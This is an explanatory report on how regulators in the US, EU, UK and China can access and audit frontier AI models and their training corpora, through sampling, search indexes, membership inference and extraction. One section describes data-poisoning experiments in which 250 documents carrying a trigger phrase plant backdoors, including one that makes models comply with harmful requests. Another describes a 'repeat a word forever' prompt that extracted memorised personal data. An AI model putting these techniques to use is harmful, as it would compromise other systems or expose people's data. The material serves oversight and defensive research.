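The US government tests AI models under agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024 and have since renegotiated their terms. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, houses the government's AI testing centre, which was called CAISI at the time. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

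Developers often supply these models with their safeguards reduced or removed. A released model usually refuses to help design a pathogen, so testing it mostly shows how well it refuses. With the refusals gone, testers can measure what the model knows, which they need to judge the danger if someone broke or bypassed the safeguards.

This is more access than the public gets, but it still mainly allows testers to study the model's behaviour. They have to trust that the model they received is otherwise the same as the one the company will sell. NIST mentions joint research and testing in classified environments, but not access to weights, training data or training records. The agreements may provide for some of these, but a developer that refused to share them would at most be breaching an agreement and would not be violating any statute.

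In 2026 the White House tried to make the arrangement more systematic. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes an order that asks companies to show the government powerful new models before releasing them. On 3 August the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating such models. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a starting date. The White House also would not say who had seen the framework, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

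Some details emerged after a meeting with large technology companies on 4 August. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the plan would exempt cheaper models that anyone can download. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News. By then a coalition from the left and the right was calling for its release. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that big companies had read the rules, while open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview.

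A government has good reason to keep its test questions secret, but not the list of materials a company is expected to provide. Without that list, outsiders can't tell whether the framework goes beyond questioning the model.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can issue civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena for documents, written answers and testimony, and can ask a federal court to enforce them. In 2023 it sent one to OpenAI, asking among many other things for a detailed account of the data used to train its models and how the company had obtained it. In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards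 and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

According to reports, these demands concern what the companies knew and promised, and the FTC has not asked for model weights or training data. The power could still help with a training-level audit. If a company had promised not to train on its customers' conversations, the FTC could demand the records that show which data went into the training run. It would first need to suspect unfair or deceptive conduct, and it would need staff who could understand the records.

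A bill in Congress would go much further. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for high-impact capabilities. Developers would have to hand over code, training data, weights and details of the training on request. A developer that released a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

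On paper, this is the most complete list in either jurisdiction, because it names the training corpus and the weights together. But a duty to "provide" weights and data to a department suggests handing over copies, and a foreign intelligence service could try to steal each copy. The EU's rules partly avoid this problem by letting officials examine weights on the developer's own machines.

### The United Kingdom: access by consent

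AISI is part of a government department and has no legal power to demand a model. The British government said in July 2024 that it would seek legislation covering the developers of the most powerful models, but the institute still depends on their consent. A company can legally withhold a model or send it only a day before release.

This has caused friction from the start. At a summit Britain hosted in November 2023, leading companies backed government testing of new models before release. Five months later, Politico reported that most had yet to give the institute pre-release access. Cooperation later improved, and the institute now sees some important models early. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which it published in December 2026, gives results from a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2.

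Consent can give testers deeper access than a statute would, because a company that trusts them may show them things no law requires it to share. But the company also chooses which models the institute tests, and when. The institute has a reason to stay on good terms with developers, because it will need their permission again to test the next model. An agency with a power like Article 92 depends less on developers' goodwill because it can demand access.

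The table sets out the position in early December 2026. "Logs" here means the records of a training run.

| Jurisdiction and route | Outputs and weights | Code | Training data and logs | Binding? | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, models: information requests (Article 91) | Information about them | Possibly, as additional information | A description of the data; raw data and logs arguable | Yes | None on record |
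| EU, models: evaluations (Article 92 and Regulation 2026/1755) | Both | Yes | Not listed | Yes | None on record |
| EU, high-risk systems (Article 74) | Tests of the system; weights for some notified bodies, as a last resort | Yes, as a last resort | Full data sets; logs only as part of the documentation | Yes, but of little use before December 2027 | None possible yet for high-risk requirements |
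| EU, products built on the maker's own model (Article 75a) | Access to the system, with explanations | Yes, for high-risk systems, as a last resort | Data sets of high-risk systems; other relevant data and records by inspection | Yes | None on record |
| EU, data protection law | Where needed to examine the use of personal data | Where needed for the same purpose | Personal data and related records | Yes | Irish inquiry into Grok, opened in 2025 |
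| US, CAISI agreements | Outputs, often with safeguards reduced; weights not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| US, FTC demands | Documents about them | Possible if relevant | Possible if relevant | Yes, through the courts | OpenAI in 2023; OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 |
| US, Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Both | Yes | Data, and details of the training | Would be, if passed | Not law |
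| UK, AISI | Whatever the developer agrees to | By agreement | By agreement | No | Tests before release, including Claude Mythos 5.2 |

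## Inspecting the training data directly

An agency that obtains a training corpus, through a statute, a court order or the developer's consent, cannot read all of it. One person reading at normal speed would need about 175,000 working years to read the 5.93 trillion tokens used to train Olmo 3. The agency can instead read a small random sample, have a program score every document, or search the whole corpus for particular text.

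### What a random sample can show

For a random sample, a computer picks documents by lot and reviewers check each one against a written definition of a fault, such as "contains a medical record". If a share *p* of the corpus is faulty, the chance that *n* random documents are all clean is

$$(1-p)^n$$

With 4,000 documents, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is 0.075%. An auditor who finds no fault in 4,000 documents can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that less than about 0.075% of the corpus is faulty. A corpus of a billion documents could still contain up to about 750,000 faulty ones.

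| Faulty documents per billion | Faulty documents expected in a sample of 4,000 | Chance that the sample contains at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 160 | Almost 100% | 74 |
| 750,000 | 3 | 95% | 4,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 4% | 300,000 |
| 250 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 12 million |

At a minute per document, one reviewer would need more than a century of full-time work to read 12 million documents. The last row matters because 250 documents can be enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a model.

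The arithmetic holds only if the agency draws the sample itself and the reviewers recognise faults when they see them. A purely random sample also contains few documents from small sources. If a collection of leaked hospital letters made up 0.1% of the documents, a sample of 4,000 would include about four of them, so an auditor who is worried about particular sources should sample each one separately. Sampling also cannot prove that the developer trained on the corpus the agency was shown. That requires evidence from the training run itself.

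### China's sampling rules

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025 sets fixed numbers for this kind of sampling. It covers the safety of generative AI services and took effect on 1 November 2025. The English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), is by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

For each type of data (text, images, audio and video), the standard's assessment method calls for two checks. People examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which at least 96% must pass. Software then examines at least 10% of all the data, using keywords or classifiers, and at least 98% must pass. The keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries and be updated weekly.

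An item fails if it contains any of 29 listed risks. A European regulator would recognize some of these, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy. Others are political, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the national image. The sampling method would work just as well with a different list.

The manual check is precise enough for a pass mark of 96%. If 4% of the items in a sample of 4,000 fail, the true share is probably between 3.4% and 4.6%. But a corpus of a billion items could pass with nearly 40 million bad ones. The software check covers far more items. A 10% sample would almost certainly include some of 250 poisoned documents, but the software would probably not flag them, because a list of banned topics would not include a trigger phrase that somebody invented.

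The standard also requires developers to sample each source before and after collecting from it, and bars them from using the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". A source can be a single website or a whole open data set. A developer that treats a large web crawl as one source could therefore include a website consisting entirely of banned material.

Assessors also check how the developer obtained its data. They pick at least 1,000 items that the developer collected itself and look for records of when and where it got them. They check another 100 for material whose owners had forbidden collection, such as pages that a website had closed to crawlers. All 100 must pass, but that gives assessors only 95% confidence that less than 3% of the data breaks the rule. For purchased data, they read a tenth of the contracts, and for users' conversations, they look for records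 of consent.

This is the most concrete official procedure for inspecting training data, and an agency elsewhere could copy it with little specialist knowledge. Who applies it, and how strictly, is less clear. The standard is written for the companies themselves and as a reference for regulators and outside assessors, and the sample sizes appear in an appendix marked "for reference". CSET's editors doubt that the stricter measures can be enforced, because Chinese developers compete so fiercely. China also has a companion standard on pretraining and fine-tuning data, but CSET had not found a public copy of the final text when it published a translation of the draft.

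### Classifiers, known files and duplicates

A classifier can score every document, including those a sample would miss, but it can also raise many false alarms. Suppose 10,000 documents in a billion contain medical records, and a classifier catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will correctly flag 9,500 documents and wrongly flag about 10 million, so only about one flagged document in a thousand will contain medical records.

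The flags are still useful, because a reviewer who reads 4,000 of the flagged documents can expect to find about four medical records, whereas 4,000 documents from the whole corpus would probably contain none. Reading the highest-scoring documents first should turn up more. But the auditor should not use the developer's classifier. If the developer has already filtered the corpus with it, the records that remain are mostly ones it can't detect.

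A program can find material that somebody has already identified by comparing files with a list, without judging their content. Police forces and child protection organisations keep hashes of known child abuse images, some of which still match after an image has been resized. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory used such lists, together with classifiers, to check LAION-5B, a public collection of links to more than five billion images that developers had used to train image generators. Outside organisations confirmed that more than 1,000 of the images it found were abuse material, and the makers of LAION-5B took the collection offline. A random sample of 4,000 images from the collection would almost certainly have included none of these.

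Some personal data follow a pattern that a program can search for. An email address has an @ sign, and a Dutch citizen service number has nine digits that satisfy an arithmetic rule. About one in eleven random nine-digit numbers also satisfies the rule, so on the open web the program will flag many product codes and phone numbers. Names and medical histories have no such pattern, so finding them takes a classifier or a search for a particular person.

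Duplicates are easier to find. A program hashes every document and looks for repeated hashes, and it can catch near copies by measuring how many short phrases two documents share. The Olmo 3 team removed about three quarters of its filtered web pages this way. Duplicates would matter to an agency because models are more likely to memorize repeated text, and because deleting one copy of somebody's medical history achieves little if 40 others remain.

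### Searching the whole corpus

An agency often knows what it is looking for, such as a novel, a patient's name or the questions in a safety test. It then needs a search tool that returns every match. Reading Olmo 3's corpus from a disk at one gigabyte a second would take more than three hours for each search. An index does most of that work in advance.

In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built such an index for open corpora totalling 5 trillion tokens. It relies on a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. If the corpus were just the word "banana", the sorted endings would be *a*, *ana*, *anana*, *banana*, *na* and *nana*. To count "an", the program finds the first and last endings that start with those letters, *ana* and *anana*, and gets the count of two from their places in the list. Because the list is sorted,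 the program can halve the search range at each step, and about 40 steps are enough for a trillion tokens.

The index stores only where each ending starts, so it takes 7 bytes per token, including the text itself. A single machine with 128 processor cores indexed 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days. After that, counting how often a phrase of any length appeared took less than 20 milliseconds on average. At the same rates, indexing Olmo 3's corpus would take about 42 terabytes of disk and eight or nine days. An agency could afford this, since the method needs no AI chips.

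The index has to cover the whole corpus because its most valuable use is often to show that something isn't there. If an agency indexes 90% of the documents and doesn't find a patient's name, the name may be in the other 10%. The index also contains the text, so a developer that hands it over is in effect sharing the corpus. A developer that refuses to do that could let officials build and use the index on the developer's own machines.

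*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses an extended version of infini-gram to search a model's training data for passages from its answers. It indexed all 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) used to train an earlier Olmo model, including its post-training data. Given an answer, the program finds the longest passages that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the most unusual ones and shows up to ten documents for each. This took about 4.5 seconds for an average answer. If a chatbot produced somebody's home address, an official could use the tool to find the training documents that contain it.

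Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that a document caused the answer. In one of their examples, the model solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, and one line of its calculation appeared word for word in the post-training data. That line worked out the number of ways to choose four things from ten and could come from thousands of exercises, so the match is no evidence that the competition problem had leaked.

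An auditor checking for leaked test questions would search the training data for long passages from the questions. Somebody still has to judge the matches because, as the infini-gram team points out, an identical sentence may be contamination or just a quotation that would naturally appear in both the test and the training data.

Exact search also fails when someone has changed the words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on copied code with renamed variables. Each new name broke a long match into short pieces that many other programs shared. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. These were preliminary tests by the rival method's developers, but the weakness follows from how exact matching works. Exact search would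 also miss a translated novel or a reworded exam question.

Anyone, including a government agency, can search several open corpora through infini-gram's public website. The tools would work just as well on the training data of closed commercial models, but no agency appears to have publicly reported using them on a developer's full corpus.

### Poisoned documents and backdoors

Data poisoning means slipping documents into training data to change what a model learns. Much of that data comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can use poisoning to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Ordinary tests tend to miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

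Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%. This was reassuring, because 0.1% of a large corpus is a huge amount of text. In October 2025, researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published what was then the largest test of this assumption.

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion weights and were trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents intended to make a model write gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more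 than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens, about a six-hundredth of the share required under the older assumption.

The number of poisoned documents also mattered much more than their share of the data in smaller experiments with other behaviours. One backdoor made an existing model switch from English to German. Others, which the team added during fine-tuning, made models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise have refused.

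The figure of 250 may not hold for every model or attack. A model that writes gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, and commercial models have far more than 13 billion weights. The models trained from scratch also did not get the post-training that commercial products do. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. But nothing in the results suggests that a bigger corpus protects a model.

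This is the hardest case for someone inspecting data. A sample of 4,000 from a billion documents has a 0.1% chance of including one of the 250. Full-text search would find them all in milliseconds, but only if the auditor already knew the trigger. Searching for phrases that occur about 250 times does not help much, because a web corpus contains a vast number of harmless ones. If somebody finds the trigger another way, for example by examining the weights, the auditor can then search the corpus for it and see which websites or suppliers the documents came from.

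### The EU's public summaries

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of new models to publish a summary of their training content. The form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers public and private data sets, crawled websites, users' data and synthetic data, and how the developer removed illegal content. The Commission calls the form a "common minimal baseline".

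The developer fills in the summary form and nobody has to compare it with the corpus, so the summary is disclosure rather than inspection. The form asks for the top 10% of crawled domain names, but Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that it was unclear whether this meant 10% for each type of content or 10% overall, and how to measure a website's size.

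Developers were slow to comply at first. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) drew up 242 measures of a summary's quality and searched for summaries to grade. By 12 January 2026 they had found five, none from a major developer.

The number of public summaries rose as enforcement approached. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin counted 39 in August. The lab typically graded them C for transparency and lower for usefulness. No developer had named the specific websites it crawled. Most said they used Common Crawl but not which version, so outsiders could not check which pages a model might have been trained on. Some of the wording was noncommittal, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a method for filtering illegal content.

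The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. This was the first known use of its new enforcement powers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules. These included developers that had published no summary or had ignored informal questions.

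By early December the lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to lack one. The requests may have increased the count, but the lab also kept searching, and some of the additions are for old Microsoft models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Apertus, the Swiss model with published data, got an A and an A+.

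These grades measure how well a company filled in the form, not whether the answers are true. The summaries are more useful to an auditor as a list of claims to check. An agency could test a statement such as "we removed known illegal images" against the corpus, if it had access.

### Inspection rooms in American copyright cases

In the United States, the outsiders who have inspected commercial training data were lawyers and experts for authors, newspapers and film studios rather than public auditors. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let representatives of several authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, view its training data at its San Francisco office. Futurism reported that this was the first time the company had given outsiders such access. The inspection was to take place in a secure room, on a computer with no connection to the internet or other networks, according to Law360's *Order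 Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024).

In the New York Times's case against Microsoft and OpenAI, the US District Court for the Southern District of New York set rules for such a room in its *Stipulation and Order re* (2025). The order covers only data that Microsoft held for post-training OpenAI's models. The newspapers' experts must give five days' notice. They work on a secured laptop with search tools and can ask for other software, which Microsoft may not unreasonably refuse. They can also leave automated searches running day and night.

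The inspectors may not bring phones or cameras. Their notes may include file names and statistics, such as the number of hits for a search, but not copied training data. If they need an extract for court, they save it in a special folder, and Microsoft has seven business days to supply it or object. Microsoft may watch through the window, but only to make sure nobody copies anything.

Under these rules, an agency could do nearly everything described in this section, including drawing a random sample, running a classifier and building an index, if the room had enough computing power. But an official who must submit software for approval a week ahead may reveal what the agency suspects.

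Courts sometimes require AI companies to do more than allow an inspection visit. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes an early 2025 order that required OpenAI to produce a training data set and the parties to file a security protocol under seal. On 29 September 2026 a judge went much further in a case against the image generator Midjourney, approving an agreement under which the company must copy all the images and videos used to train versions 4 to 8 of its models into cloud storage controlled by the film studios' lawyers, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026).

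The Midjourney order weakens the argument that a corpus is too large or too secret for anyone outside the company to examine. But the public learns little from these inspections, because the experts' findings are usually confidential unless they come out in court. The experts also look only for what their clients own, so a newspaper's expert has no reason to search for medical records.

### Which questions the data can settle

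In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues argue that training data alone cannot show whether a system meets a standard of behaviour. In their example, the same records of past job applicants can produce hiring software that discriminates or software that does not, depending on how the developer uses them. An auditor who saw only the records could at best say which kinds of system were likely.

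The argument is right about behaviour, because a language model's behaviour also depends on the training settings, the order of the data and the rewards used in post-training. Even the poisoning experiments support it. Models that had all learned the same backdoor lost it at different speeds when training continued on clean text. This was apparently because the poisoned documents had been spread differently through the earlier training, though the researchers tried too few arrangements to explain why. The data can still give an auditor a strong lead. If every example of a good engineer in a hiring data set is a man, the auditor knows to test whether the finished system favours men.

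But several laws apply to the data regardless of what the model does. Possessing child abuse images is a crime in most countries, so a confirmed match in the corpus is enough to establish a violation without testing the model.

In privacy cases, finding a patient's record in the training data proves that the company collected it, but the data can't show whether the company had a legal ground to do so. Similarly, in copyright cases, a search can show that a developer copied a novel, and how many times, but a court still has to decide whether the copying was lawful. In American cases, this often means deciding whether the fair use exception applies, which can depend partly on what the model does with the book.

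A consumer protection agency could test a promise such as "we do not train on your conversations". An investigator would open ordinary accounts and type a few invented sentences that exist nowhere else. After the company had trained its next model, the agency would demand access to the training corpus and search for those sentences. Finding even one would show that the company had broken its promise, or that the conversations had leaked into the data by some other route. Finding none would be weaker evidence that the company had kept its promise, because it might have reworded the conversations before using them or kept them in a data set that it did not hand over.

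## Inferring from a finished model what it was trained on

An agency often has a model but not the data it was trained on. The developer may have published only the weights, deleted the data, or stored it in a country where the agency has no powers. The agency can still test the model. Training adjusts the weights to make each training document slightly more probable, so the model should predict those documents a little better than similar ones it wasn't trained on. Membership inference tests for that difference.

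### Testing a single document

The auditor first measures how badly the model predicts the document. For a text *x* of *T* tokens, this is the average loss per token:

$$\ell(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The calculation requires the probability the model assigns to each token. Many commercial interfaces do not return these probabilities for text the user supplies, so an agency would have to ask for grey-box access.

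A low loss on a document is weak evidence by itself that the model was trained on it. A standard rental contract has a low loss in almost any model, because thousands of other contracts use the same phrases. A page of a doctor's abbreviations has a high loss even in a model trained on it. The auditor therefore compares the loss with that of a reference model, trained on similar data without the document. If the doctor's page has a loss of 3.9 in the reference model and 3.6 in the model under investigation, the gap of 0.3 is some evidence that the page was in the corpus.

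*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) describes substitutes for a reference model that need fewer resources. One divides the model's loss on a text by the text's compressed size. Another changes a few words and checks how much the loss rises.

Finally, the auditor sets a threshold by scoring texts that cannot have been in the corpus. If 10 of 1,000 such texts pass, the false-positive rate is 1%. The true-positive rate is the share of texts from the corpus that pass.

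The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) is a more thorough version. As *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) explains, the auditor trains many reference models, some with the document and some without, and fits a bell curve to the losses in each group. The score is the ratio of the heights of the two curves at the loss *ℓ* of the model under investigation:

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\ell;\,\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\ell;\,\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

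If the losses average 2.90 with the document and 3.00 without it, and both curves have a standard deviation of 0.05, a loss of 2.88 is about 16 times as likely when the document was in the corpus. This method is expensive because a reliable estimate usually takes dozens of reference models.

### Why the false-positive rate has to be tiny

Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC, the probability that a random document from the corpus scores higher than a random document from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. An AUC of 0.6 could mean that a test is slightly better than guessing on every document, or that it identifies a fifth of the corpus with certainty and is no better than guessing on the rest. The second test would be far more useful to an investigator, so researchers also report the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1% or 0.1%.

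As with classifiers that scan a corpus, even a very low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. An agency might test 100,000 patient letters, 1% of which were in the training corpus, using a test with a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It would correctly flag 50 of the 1,000 letters that were in the corpus and wrongly flag 99 of the other 99,000, so only about a third of the flagged letters would have been in the corpus. If half of the letters had been in the corpus, the same test would have flagged 2,500 correctly and 50 wrongly, and 98% of its flags would have been right. The agency usually has no good way of knowing what share of the letters were in the corpus.

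*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that the share of correct flags fell far below near-perfect when the models were well trained and few candidates were in the training data. The scores still ranked candidates usefully, so an agency could use them to decide which documents to ask the developer about first, without treating any one score as a finding.

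### Results on language models

Duan and colleagues tried five tests on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion weights. Its training corpus, the Pile, is public and includes a portion that the developers did not train on, so the researchers could check the tests' results. The AUC stayed below 0.6 for every kind of text except computer code. The best result on Wikipedia articles was 0.579.

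They suggest two reasons. Developers train large models on huge corpora and usually use each document about once, so a single document leaves little trace. Documents outside the corpus are also hard to distinguish from those inside it because their text overlaps. On average, more than 30% of the seven-word sequences in the held-out Wikipedia articles also appeared in the training data.

Earlier studies had reported much better results, often by comparing documents from before a model's cutoff date with newer ones. Duan and colleagues reproduced the effect by replacing the held-out Wikipedia articles with articles written from August 2023 onwards, more than three years after those in the corpus. The best AUC for the same model rose from 0.579 to 0.796, because the test was partly detecting new names and topics. An agency that compared a newspaper's old articles with its recent ones could make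 the same mistake.

Some classifiers do well on such comparisons without using the model. In *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024), a "blind" baseline of this kind reached an AUC of 0.79 on code from GitHub, and a test using the model's loss reached 0.81. But at a low false-positive rate, the blind baseline identified none of the code from the corpus, while the best test that used the model identified about 60% of it. AUC alone can therefore overstate or understate how well a test detects training data.

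The tests may have failed because they were weak. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) examined this possibility by running the likelihood-ratio attack on models with 10 million to 1 billion weights. The team trained more than 4,000 reference models, each on a random half of a pool of web pages, and typically used 128 of them for each attack. The attack clearly beat guessing, but its AUC never reached 0.7 under normal training conditions, and for the largest model it was 0.553. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 barely raised the AUC, but training one model on the same pages ten times raised it to about 0.8.

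An agency could hardly use this method on a commercial model. Training 128 models like the larger Olmo 3 would take about 15 years on the machines that trained that model in six weeks.

In the cleanest experiment so far, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (October 2026), Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues re-ran the final 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, a small predecessor of Olmo 3. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair to add to the training data. The Allen Institute's original run used the same data in the same order except for these additions, so it showed what the model would have been like without them.

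In 85% of pairs, a new document added once gained more probability relative to the original run than its partner did. Yet the test detected only 3.8% of the added documents at a false-positive rate of 1%. A refinement that allowed for random variation within each document raised this to 8.8%. Investigators would not normally have such a good reference model. With a more realistic one, trained on the same data in a different order, the two versions of the test detected 3.7% and 8.1%. Without a reference model, no test detected more than 1.6%.

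Detection rates varied widely around these averages. With a separate threshold for each source, the test detected 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange but only 5.5% of scientific papers. Repetition again made detection more likely. The test detected about 6% of papers added once, 41% of those added four times and 79% of those added eight times, though these figures are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level. Most of the effect also remained after post-training, which matters to an agency that can test only the finished model.

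### Testing a whole collection

A publisher may care less about one article than about whether a developer used its archive. Many weak signals can add up to strong evidence. The auditor pairs each suspect document with a similar one from outside the corpus, takes the difference between their scores and tests whether the average difference is above zero. The number of pairs needed is roughly

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.64 + 0.84}{d}\right)^2$$

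where *d* is the average difference divided by its standard deviation. The two constants allow for a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting real use. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment *d* was 0.71, so 13 pairs were enough. With a reference model trained on the same data in a different order, it took 14. With a published checkpoint from before the final stage of training, which an outsider could actually get, it took 87.

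This is called dataset inference. It needs only modest computing power if a suitable reference model exists, but finding the matching documents is harder. A newspaper might use articles that it edited but never published, though editors may have dropped those articles because they differed from the ones that ran. A larger collection doesn't remove this bias, and can make a wrong answer look more certain. *PANORAMIA*, by Kazmi, Lautraite and colleagues, uses computer-generated texts for the comparison, but it needs some of the training data, which an outside investigator may not have.

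### Extracting memorized text

A model sometimes reproduces part of its training data word for word. In the usual test, an auditor gives the model the first 50 tokens of a document and checks whether it continues with the next 50. The auditor can do this with black-box access and a copy of the document.

Because software picks tokens partly at random, one failed attempt proves little. If the model has a probability *q* of producing the passage, the chance of getting it at least once in *n* attempts is

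$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With token probabilities, an auditor can calculate *q* directly instead of prompting the model thousands of times. Cooper and colleagues did this in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) and found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of the first Harry Potter book. It had memorized far less of most of the other books they tested.

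Extraction can also work without a document to start from. In 2023 researchers told ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever. It eventually began producing other text, some of it copied from the training data, including people's contact details. With similar prompts and about $200 of queries, they extracted more than 10,000 memorized passages, which they confirmed against a large collection of web text. OpenAI blocked this kind of prompt, but blocking a prompt does not remove memorized text from the weights.

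Failing to extract a document from a model is weak evidence that the document was absent from the training corpus. Hayes and colleagues examined the 1,000 documents that their attack ranked as most likely to be in the corpus, and 713 of them were. They could not extract any of those 713 at a realistic rate, since even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An agency testing for privacy leaks therefore needs to test both whether documents can be extracted and whether their presence in the corpus can be inferred, because passing one test does not imply passing the other.

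### Tracing an answer to training documents

If a chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime, a regulator may want to know which documents led to the accusation. Since a matching passage in the corpus is no proof of a cause, researchers use influence functions to estimate how much more probable the answer became because of a particular document:

$$I(d,a) = \nabla L(a)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(d)$$

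∇*L*(*d*) and ∇*L*(*a*) are the gradients of the loss on the document and the answer, and *H* describes how the loss curves as the weights change. The score is high when adjusting the weights to fit the document would also make the answer more probable. For a model with 32 billion weights, *H* would have about 10^21 entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) estimated how much individual training documents influenced the outputs of models with up to 52 billion weights. Influence was usually spread over many documents, so a regulator should not expect to trace an output to a single one. The auditor also needs the weights and the candidate documents. Calculating the gradient for a document takes about as much computation as training on it once, so scoring a whole corpus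 would take roughly as much as pretraining.

Influence estimates cannot replace a membership test, because the formula gives a score for any text, whether or not it was in the corpus. They are most useful to an agency that already has the training data.

### Whether a test can prove that a developer used a document

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that these tests usually cannot prove that a model was trained on a particular document. A convincing test has to show that its result would be unlikely if the developer had not used the document. This requires knowing how the same model would have scored if it had been trained without the document, but an outsider who lacks the rest of the training data cannot train that model. Comparing the document with others works only if they are alike in every relevant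 way, and the Wikipedia example shows that this is easy to get wrong.

Banaei and colleagues' results support this. Adding scientific papers to the training data also raised the probability that the model assigned to similar papers they had not added. This side effect was almost twice as large as the effect of adding a particular paper. Without closely matched papers for comparison, an investigator could easily mistake training on the same subject for training on the same document.

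A good enough reference model would answer much of the objection, as the run with a different data order shows. But an agency would need most of the training data to build one, and with that data it could search for the document directly.

Zhang and colleagues accept planted markers, among other kinds of evidence. Before publishing a page, its owner writes 1,000 random strings, picks one at random and puts it on the page. After the model comes out, the owner calculates the model's loss on all 1,000 strings. If the page was not in the training corpus, the published string has only a one in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss. The random choice guarantees this false-positive rate, so the owner needs no reference model and no assumptions about the corpus. An agency could type such strings into a chatbot to check, without seeing the training data, a developer's promise not to train on conversations.

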